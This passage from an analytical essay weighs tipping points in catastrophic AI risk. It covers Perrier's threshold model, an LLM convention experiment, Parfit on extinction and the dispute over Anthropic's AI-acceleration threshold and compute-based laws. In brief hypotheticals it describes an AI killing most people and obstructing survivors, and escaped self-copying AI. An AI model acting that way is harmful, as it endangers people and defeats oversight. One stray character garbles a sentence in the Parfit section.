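Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies this kind of mathematics to AI. In the model, an AI system stays in a safe state with zero loss unless a randomly varying quantity *α* exceeds a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a distant state and the loss can be enormous. Perrier concludes that the probability of a very large loss is nearly the same as the probability that *α* exceeds this value, so monitoring *α* and keeping it well below the critical value could limit the risk.

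The second half of that conclusion follows from setting the loss to zero below the line, because staying below the line then prevents all the damage. Perrier assumes that the line exists and leaves open what *α* measures. It might be computing power, the degree to which a system acts as an agent, or the intensity of attacks on it. If losses instead rose smoothly with *α* from the start, a developer who stayed below any chosen value would still face part of the risk.

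Perrier also concludes that losses have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than under a bell curve. This doesn't follow even if we grant the critical value. The proof assumes that the system's state grows without limit as *α* falls toward the critical value, which would put the largest losses just above it. But in Perrier's main example, a fold, the state grows with the square root of the distance above the critical value. Losses are then smallest just above that value, and a huge loss requires *α* to go far beyond it.

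How common extreme losses are therefore depends on how often *α* goes that far, which is a separate assumption. Suppose the loss equals the distance above the line. If that distance follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the chance of a loss above 20, once *α* has crossed the line, is about one in 500 million. If the chance of exceeding a distance *y* is instead 1/(1 + *y*), the chance of a loss above 20 is about 5%, even though the critical value is the same.

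Another problem with the example is that Perrier's fold has no stable state below the critical value, so the system has no safe state to leave. The model shows why it would be valuable to find a critical value for some measurable property of AI systems, but it can't be evidence that one exists.

### Critics of tipping points, and their critics

Ecologists have more data on tipping points than almost anyone, but a large study in 2020 found few. The researchers pooled 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. But if thresholds were common, responses should also vary more widely beyond some level of pressure, because some ecosystems would tip and others wouldn't. Only three of the 36 fitted that pattern convincingly, and none had responses that fell into two separate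 groups. The researchers concluded that managers shouldn't expect to find safe limits in such data.

Other ecologists replied that pooling data can hide thresholds, which the original researchers' simulations had also shown. If 100 lakes each turned murky abruptly, but at phosphorus levels spread evenly between 50 and 150 micrograms per litre, the share of murky lakes would rise smoothly, by one percentage point per microgram. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* adds that records such as lake sediments contain several cases of ecosystems reorganising after conditions changed. A study of human influence would face the same difficulty. If influence fell abruptly in each country, but at different levels of AI adoption, the world average could still decline steadily.

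The ecologists who replied also argued that people can act cautiously without knowing exactly where a threshold is. One experiment they cited is less encouraging than they suggest. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had volunteers play a game about preventing a climate disaster. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always cooperated enough to avoid the disaster, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. A warning about an AI tipping point that nobody can locate might also have little effect.

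In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) object to the term "tipping point", which researchers now apply to ocean currents, migration, electric cars and food waste. Even the climate examples have little in common. The loss of ice sheets feeds on itself but is slow by human standards, while summer sea ice in the Arctic shrinks roughly in proportion to warming. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming. In some climate models, identical emissions only sometimes lead to a collapse.

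Kopp and colleagues think such uncertain thresholds are a poor basis for policy, and they are even more doubtful about tipping points in society. Societies keep changing, and people keep contesting the results of supposedly irreversible changes. Later evidence has cast doubt even on the original example of a social tipping point, the claim that white residents left American neighbourhoods in large numbers once the non-white share passed a certain level.

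Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, share some of these worries. They warn that the concept of tipping points could decline as catastrophe theory did. That theory was fashionable in the 1970s and was applied in fields from biology to linguistics, but it fell out of favor partly because its claims were hard to test. Börner and Dijkstra want to keep the concept of tipping points but define it more strictly. On their definition, a system has tipped if its response to pressure stops being roughly proportional, it then settles into a different pattern for at least as long as the change took, and researchers can attribute the change to a specific self-amplifying process.

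They also point out that random disturbances can tip a system before it reaches its critical value. In the table above, a shock of 0.11 is enough at *a* = 0.38. Two societies under the same pressure could therefore end up differently, as in the climate models that Kopp and colleagues cite. A critical value may still exist, but staying just below it isn't safe.

### An experiment with language-model agents

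Researchers have produced tipping points in groups of AI agents, though in a much simpler setting than a government or an economy. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents pick a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember only their last few interactions, and the prompt doesn't mention that they belong to a group. Even so, groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from always settled on one.

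The researchers then started with groups that all used the same one of two letters, and introduced committed agents that always used the other. The whole group switched if there were enough committed agents, and otherwise stayed mixed. The share needed ranged from about 2% (a single agent in a group of 48) with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67%, a majority, with Llama-2-70b-Chat. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents gave up the less favoured letter without any committed agents. Theoretical models suggest a critical size between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people supported 25%.

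This tipping point arises because agents do better when they match their partners, so each agent that switches gives the others more reason to switch. But Ashery and colleagues built that incentive into the game, and it is unclear whether anything similar governs how much say people have in an institution. The minority sizes needed to tip the group are also approximate. For most of the models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time. In a group of 24, adding one agent also changes the minority's share by about four percentage points.

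Another result may matter more for institutions that use many AI agents. When agents had no memory of earlier interactions, they showed no clear preference between the letters Q and M, yet groups tended to settle on M. The groups' preference came from how agents reacted to particular sequences of successes and failures. A company that tests one copy of a model at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears only when copies interact. Ashery and colleagues didn't test groups that included people, so their study doesn't show how many AI agents it would take to overturn a human convention.

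### Telling a tipping point from a steady decline

Researchers would have to measure human influence before they could find out whether its loss has a tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of laws. Most of these measure participation, which isn't quite the same as influence. A company could let AI make 90% of its decisions and still change course whenever its customers objected.

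A more direct measure of human influence would be how far institutions move when people change their minds. Suppose a ten-point rise in public support for a policy used to raise its chance of becoming law by five points, and now raises it by one. By this measure, citizens would have lost 80% of their influence, whoever drafts the laws. Wages would be a poor substitute because, in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete.

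The clearest test is what happens to human influence when AI adoption stops increasing. If the decline is steady, influence should level off soon afterwards. If society has passed a tipping point, influence should keep falling, and for a while the fall should speed up. Researchers could look for industries or regions where adoption paused for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of chips. If adoption later fell, they could also check whether influence recovers or shows hysteresis. They would have to wait long enough, because a system that merely reacts slowly can look as if it has hysteresis, as Börner and Dijkstra note. If repealing a law usually takes ten years, a failure to recover within five is weak evidence of hysteresis.

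Oil states are probably the best existing source of data. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens. World oil prices change for reasons that mostly have little to do with how any one country treats its people, which makes cause and effect easier to separate. But political scientists disagree about the results. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since the 1970s, when governments began to keep more of the profits. Even the richest oil states have needed human soldiers and officials, so this comparison could understate the effect of AI.

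Researchers could also try to estimate the gain of the loops. They would need to know how much political influence people lose when they lose economic influence, how much that political loss further reduces their economic influence, and how strongly elections, courts and protest counteract these losses. The strength of these restraints may matter most, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on them weakening as AI spreads. In the equation with gain *k*, even a constant reinforcing loop can start to produce tipping points if the opposing force weakens enough.

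Early warning signs of the kind that Carpenter and colleagues found would be much harder to detect in a society than in a lake. As recovery from disturbances slows, the correlation between one year's deviation from the trend and the next year's should rise. But even if it rose from 0.3 to 0.7, researchers could barely distinguish the rise from chance by comparing two 30-year periods of annual data, which would take sixty years to collect. More frequent measures, such as monthly polls matched with government decisions, would help only if human influence could recover from a disturbance within months.

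## Extinction compared with the death of almost everyone

A society that has lost influence over its institutions might win some of it back, but a species that dies out does not return. Many people who worry about AI therefore treat human extinction as different in kind from every smaller disaster. The best-known argument for this view is older than the worry about AI. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

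- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit expected most people to think that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills 100%. He believed that the second difference is "very much greater".

If only deaths count, most people are right that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone else adds another 80 million. Parfit thought the再second difference was greater because he was also considering everyone who might live later. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so if civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, less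 than a second of it would have passed.

He thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would count the happiness of all the people who never got to live. People who care little about totals could point to science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements in all three are probably still to come.

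### Why zero is special

If the 80 million survivors of the 99% war grew in number by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again after about 460 years. A population of zero would never recover, which makes zero an *absorbing state*, a state that a process cannot leave once it enters. Nothing would restart humanity after extinction, whereas Fermi's pile had no absorbing state, because uranium spontaneously emits neutrons that can restart a chain reaction after it has died out.

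The difference between zero and any other number of survivors is sharp, but that doesn't by itself make extinction bad. A family name can also die out permanently, and few people mind. Parfit's claim also needs the premise that what would have come later matters a great deal, so it is about a difference in value.

It also depends on what happens after the 99% war. Let *F* be the number of future lives we could expect if there were peace, and *p* the share of them we could still expect after the 99% war. If each death and each missing future life counts as one life lost, then:

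- the step from peace to the 99% war costs 7.92 billion + (1 − *p*)*F*
- the last step costs 0.08 billion + *pF*

The last step is therefore worse if

$$(2p - 1)F > 7.84 \text{ billion}$$

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity could have at least 10¹⁶ future lives. With so many future lives, the deaths in the war barely affect the comparison, and the last step is worse whenever *p* is above one half. Parfit's claim thus requires humanity to keep more than half of its prospects after losing 99% of its members. If it kept only 30%, most of the loss would come before the last step.

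### A remnant that might not recover

Bad luck alone threatens only very small groups. Suppose each woman has on average 1.01 daughters who grow up, with the number following a Poisson distribution. The formula used earlier for escaped AI copies then gives a group with 20 women a 67% chance of dying out eventually. The chance is 14% with 100 women and about one in 20,000 with 500.

A large group dies out only if something keeps the average number of daughters per woman below one. Even then, 40 million women with 0.9 daughters each would take more than 4,000 years to dwindle to one, which leaves a long time for conditions to improve. But extinction can also become unavoidable while billions are still alive. If everyone became sterile tomorrow, the last person might not die for a century, but only a new technology could prevent extinction.

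Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from completed extinction. They argue that anyone who predicts extinction from AI must explain more than how AI could cause a very large disaster. People are scattered and live in different ways, so some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

Besides extinction, their list includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. If either destroyed most of what is valuable about the future, it would be bad for much the same reason as extinction.

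AI could also make *p* much lower than a war would. Survivors of a nuclear war would face a ruined world, but the bombs would already have exploded. If an AI system killed 99% of people and kept running, it might oppose the survivors' efforts to rebuild. If *p* were below one half, the 99% catastrophe would be a greater loss than the further step to extinction.

### What people think of the last step

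Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They described three outcomes to 1,251 British participants: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction.

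The researchers repeated this with 855 Americans. They also gave a shorter version to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who had named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) as their most important cause. Each participant saw one version of the scenario. The table gives the share who thought the last step was the greater loss.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Focused on existential risk |
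|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people see a greater difference between peace and the death of almost everyone than between the death of almost everyone and extinction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future unless someone mentions it. Consistent with this explanation, the reminder doubled the share who saw the second difference as greater in both countries. But the reminder explicitly told participants to consider long-term consequences, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

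The happy-future version described a better future, but it also said that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, whereas the plain version left this open. Someone who doubts that the survivors could rebuild has good reason to think that the 80% catastrophe is the greater loss. Part of the rise from 50% to 77% among British participants may therefore be due to the statement about recovery.

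The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, which was about a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version. Including them lowers the share from 37% to 24%.

People can think extinction is very bad without making its prevention a priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

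The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to deserve top priority. In a later experiment, some participants first considered a risk to everyone in a city of a million. They then required a 9.5% chance of extinction, compared with 20% for other participants, but gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the others did.

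### Do people who never exist lose anything?

Everyone alive today will die whether or not humanity survives. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference seems to be whether others will outlive them. Philosophers disagree about whether and why that matters.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts the positions into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves. *Further-loss views* add the loss of what would have come later. On *pro-extinctionist views*, it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though the way it ended could still be terrible.

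A common argument for an equivalence view is that people who never exist lose nothing, because there is no one to be deprived of a life. If this is correct, going from 99% of people dying to everyone dying adds 80 million deaths, and the billion years Parfit says humanity could have left are irrelevant.

Parfit partly answered this by pointing out that policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so two energy policies would eventually lead to different people being born. If one of them causes a disaster centuries from now, its victims can't complain that the other would have been better for them, because under the other policy they would never have existed. Yet choosing the disastrous policy still seems wrong, so an outcome can apparently be worse without being worse for anyone.

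That doesn't show that creating happy people is good, though. Someone can believe that future people should have good lives, if there are any, without caring how many there are. And when Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, gives a reason that doesn't depend on counting happy lives. He considers the view that humanity has *final value*: it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art might be, and the right response is to preserve it. On this view, extinction destroys something that survives the 99% war, even if humanity would have lasted only a few more centuries. The zebra result fits this view, since few people who regret the loss of a species are thinking of the happiness of future zebras.

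If humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake, the last step from the death of almost everyone to extinction is different from the earlier deaths, but not automatically worse than 7.92 billion of them. People readily admire a great work of art, but they are far less willing to let someone die to save it. A supporter of Frick's reason would still have to say how much weight humanity's survival has.

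### How much future is there to lose?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that high estimates of existential risk then make it less valuable to prevent a catastrophe, not more. Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and a risk *r* of being cut off by extinction. The expected value of the future is

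$$V = v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

This is the sum used for neutrons in a subcritical reactor, without its first term. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the expected future is worth 999 centuries. At 20%, it is worth only four. Removing all the risk in this century alone would raise that to five centuries, and the gain is one century for every value of *r*.

Parfit's comparison can reverse in this model. Suppose recovery from the 99% war takes five centuries, which we'll count as worthless for simplicity. Humanity has to survive those centuries to regain its future, so *p* is (1 − *r*)⁵. That is 99.5% if the risk per century, *r*, is 0.1%, but only 33% if it is 20%. If *r* is above about 13%, more is lost between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and extinction.

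Future centuries might be better or more populous than ours. If their value grows in proportion to time, removing this century's risk is worth five present centuries at *r* = 20%. If their value grows with the square of time, removing it is worth 45. Thorstad thinks the best reply is instead the *time of perils* hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

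For example, suppose the risk is 20% this century, 20% next century, and 0.1% in every century after that. The future is then worth about 641 centuries, and removing this century's risk is worth about 160. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, but *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that it needs only a modest chance of being true. A 1% chance that risk falls to one in a million per century after the next would alone make removing this century's risk worth about 1,600 centuries.

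*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. This view assumes much more than it seems to, because even odds of surviving that long would require an average extinction risk of about one in 14 million per century. It is hard to rule out a risk that low, but anyone who relies on it should accept that their argument depends mostly on a small chance of an enormous future.

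### From one death to billions of headaches

Parfit argues that extinction would be enormously worse than other disasters. A stronger claim is that no number of smaller harms could equal it. *Spectrum arguments*, which resemble the sorites paradox but concern value, challenge claims of this kind.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, considered the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. He argued against it in steps, with room for more in between:

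- Enough mutilations are worse than one death.
- Enough broken ankles are worse than those mutilations.
- Enough sprained ankles are worse than those broken ankles.
- Enough mild headaches are worse than those sprains.
- Therefore, enough mild headaches are worse than one death.

Someone can resist the conclusion by rejecting one of the steps. They must then say that one harm is worse than any number of slightly lesser harms. Death is the natural candidate for such a harm, but Norcross replies that a single death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

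The alternative is to deny that "worse than" is *transitive*, that is, to deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. Norcross imagines a driver whose runaway trolley will kill one person, break a million legs or cause ten billion headaches, depending on the track. Suppose the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches. Then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

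The philosopher Larry Temkin, developing an example by Stuart Rachels, thought we should take this possibility seriously. He started with a very long life that includes two years of torture. Each step makes the pain slightly milder but doubles how long it lasts, which seems to make the life worse. After 24 steps, the person has a mild hangnail for more than 32 million years. Yet the life with the hangnail seems better than the life with the torture.

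Temkin suggested that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail could never score more than 1 however long it lasted. Norcross pointed out that the scores would then have to rise at every step from the torture to the hangnail and still end up below 7, which is impossible. He also distrusted our intuitions about lives of 32 million years, in which two years is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes in a life of 80 years.

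Norcross gives the everyday example of a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States. It would save many lives, and the benefit of driving faster is mostly convenience, but most people don't think the country is obliged to impose it. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) also uses risk to argue that enough small harms can be worse than a death. If five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is five, which is worse than one. So if a day's headache is worse than such a risk, five million headaches are worse than one death.

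Parfit denied that spectrum arguments are sorites arguments, because each grain of sand is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step along a spectrum makes things better or worse. In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer thinks this difference isn't enough. He thinks a better one is that where we start calling sand a heap is only a matter of description, while a sharp break in value would mean that a slight difference in harm makes a radical difference in how bad things are, which is much stranger. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity*, and gives the example of someone who deserves hell instead of heaven because of one extra mild obscenity.

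A small change can have a large effect without hypersensitivity if it causes many further changes, as when a feather tips a balanced scale and knocks over a row of dominoes. Extinction seems to be a similar case. The death of the last few people able to have children adds little to a huge death toll, but it prevents every later generation.

### Can ordinary harm from AI equal an extinction?

There is only one humanity, so we can't compare one extinction with a million near-extinctions. We can instead vary how likely each outcome is. One such sequence starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance that an AI system causes extinction. Next is a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors with a 1% chance of recovery, then a higher chance of one that leaves them with a 2% chance. The sequence continues through disasters that kill billions and then millions, and ends with the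 certainty of some ordinary harm, such as a large number of fatal accidents.

If a sufficient increase in probability makes up for the lower severity at each step, then enough ordinary harm is worse than a tiny chance of extinction. At Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives lost, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, so a medical AI system that carried this risk but saved a million lives would be well worth using. But if no amount of ordinary harm could equal an extinction, and we weigh harms by their probability, nobody should use the system, however many lives it saved.

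Ignoring very small chances is a mistake, because many small risks can add up to a serious one. Parfit listed it among his "five mistakes in moral mathematics". If a catastrophe leaves a few survivors with only a 1% chance of recovery, they preserve only 1% of the expected future. The expected loss grows gradually as that chance shrinks, so a large enough increase in probability can make up for the step from a few survivors to none. Parfit's reasoning therefore supports treating extinction as very many times worse than other harms, but not infinitely worse.

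Someone who values humanity for its own sake could hold that the difference in kind comes when the last person dies, whatever the survivors' prospects were. Taken strictly, this view implies that one more month of life for ten doomed survivors would outweigh any amount of earlier suffering.

Lasting harms from AI can also grow with the length of the future. If AI permanently made every later life 1% less valuable, the loss would be about as great as that from a 1% chance of extinction, by the same utilitarian calculation that makes extinction so much worse than the death of almost everyone. Someone who gives extinction great weight because the future is long should therefore also worry about permanent harms that kill nobody.

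## Threshold lines set by companies and laws

Companies and lawmakers have to decide when an AI system needs stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone has found a critical value. They usually choose a number and attach duties to it. Such a line can be as useful as a speed limit, but people can easily mistake it for a fact about the technology. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and its reviewers argued about whether the company's progress had become twice as fast, although no particular change occurs at that speed.

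### How Anthropic worded its threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It lists abilities that call for stronger safeguards, including the automation of AI research. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic reaches that threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

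The acceleration counts if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

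Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each triple in a year, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the increase would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. According to the policy, this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress.

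Anthropic seems further from replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a test in which models must diagnose problems the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic takes a score of 85% as a sign that a model could fully substitute for those staff, and its best internal model scored 62.8%. But AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced everyone. METR had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility.

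### The dispute over 1.97

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models as of 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

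Even in the public version, Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold, because its best internal benchmarks were barely keeping up with its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its published review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

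The estimates kept changing. According to Mowshowitz, the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Including unreleased models raised the figure to about 1.9.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a public share offering. In early November, Cotra quoted Anthropic's statement in the offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

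These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different dates. A speed-up slightly below twofold in July and about twofold in October would fit nearly all of them. The case is still borderline, because Anthropic has crossed the threshold on some reasonable readings of its policy but not on others.

The size of the speed-up depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained stretch. If the fastest three generations in that period progressed 10% faster than average, a speed-up of 1.97 over the average would be 1.79 over the fastest stretch. The policy also refers to aggregate capabilities, but METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

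The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to reach, because a company that expects its progress to double meets that part of the definition before the doubling happens. A company that says it "may imminently meet" the threshold is not quite saying that it expects to. Offering documents warn investors about many things that might happen, so the phrase is weak evidence of whether the company expects to meet the threshold.

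Even if everyone agreed on the wording, nobody could measure the difference between a speed-up of 1.97 and a speed-up of two. On the policy's example figures, the first corresponds to a 76-fold increase in computing power per year and the second to an 81-fold increase. METR's confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to distinguish them. The phrase "around twice as quickly", from Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), is about as precise as the evidence allows.

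Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the company in control of most of the evidence about its own threshold. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Nothing special happens at two

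The threshold is meant to warn of a runaway loop, but a loop with a constant gain of 0.5 can permanently double the pace of progress without running away. A speed-up of 1.97 times corresponds to a gain of 0.492, and even a tenfold speed-up corresponds to a gain of 0.9. A loop with a gain below one could therefore reach any threshold Anthropic set, however high.

The warning can also come late. Algorithmic progress speeds itself up when the elasticity *E* is above one. Suppose *E* is 1.1. With staff and chips held fixed, the pace of progress doubles only after algorithms have become about a thousand times more efficient. If efficiency was tripling each year at the start, that takes about four and a half years, and the acceleration would have been self-sustaining throughout without triggering the warning.

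Mowshowitz quotes the August report as calling a doubling a "potential early warning", and Anthropic doesn't claim that two is a critical value. The threat it considers most acute is compounding progress equivalent to between a thousandfold and a ten-billionfold increase in computing power within a year.

That is closer to the threshold than it sounds. If the normal increase is ninefold a year, a thousandfold increase is only 3.1 times the normal pace, and a ten-billionfold increase is 10.5 times. METR said a threefold speed-up wouldn't have surprised it. But steady progress at three times the old pace would lack the compounding that worries Anthropic most.

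If the pace took a year to double and kept accelerating at the same rate, it would go from 2 to 3.1 times normal in about eight months. METR published its review nearly four months after the date it assessed, so about half of the warning time would have passed before the public learned that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold.

### What crossing the line would change

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic says in its policy that it will complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve its own attempts to break its safeguards. It will also publish the results and have at least one outside expert review them. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing this list, and that completing it wouldn't be enough.

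The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only in certain circumstances. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer thought it had a significant lead. Because the leading companies are close in capability, this condition may never apply.

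Earlier, stricter versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

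Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworded it in February, April and July 2026. The July change addressed cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady or falling. For example, if progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI restored it to its old pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue.

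That is a sensible reason, and the change brings the definition closer to the mechanism that worries Anthropic. But the change also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold, and it took effect a week before the date that the August report covered. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In 2023, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, and reaching it would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing, because it had decided that those abilities, at the level it first considered, didn't justify the stricter safeguards.

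Mowshowitz expects companies to keep changing their lines, or finding other ways to ignore them, when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants companies to face real consequences if they change a rule in response to a pending event.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 forum post, defends flexibility. It grants that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but points out that AI changes fast, so a company that binds itself tightly may end up bound to a bad rule. It asks people to judge each policy change on its merits. Outsiders can do that only if they see the evidence behind the change, and for this threshold they mostly can't see it.

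### A line for recursive self-improvement

Other organisations are looking for a line that doesn't depend on one company's policy. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has an $875,000 grant for work on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors. The institute's *IST Launches RSI Initiative* says there are no agreed signals for when such behaviour should trigger closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* lists "actionable risk thresholds" among the project's aims.

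In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series, Jackson asks how to tell true recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

The question about configurations is promising because the same model can have very different roles in developing AI. In one laboratory, it might suggest changes to a training program while engineers decide which ones to test. In another, it might choose the changes, run the tests and start training its successor overnight. An inspector could check who approves each step without estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

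A line based on whether a human is in charge would still be a matter of choice, because an engineer who approves a hundred changes an hour without reading them is technically in charge, and a fully automated loop may improve nothing. But "a person must approve the start of every training run" is a rule that people can follow and auditors can check, unlike "progress must not double".

### Lines drawn in training compute

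Lawmakers have mostly chosen a quantity that is easier to measure, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the *floating-point operation* (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. For a standard language model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens of text, the total is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between them. Training the smaller model on 24 trillion tokens would have put it over the threshold, but nothing unusual would have happened to the model at that point.

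The main laws attach different duties to crossing their lines:

| Law | Line | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. |
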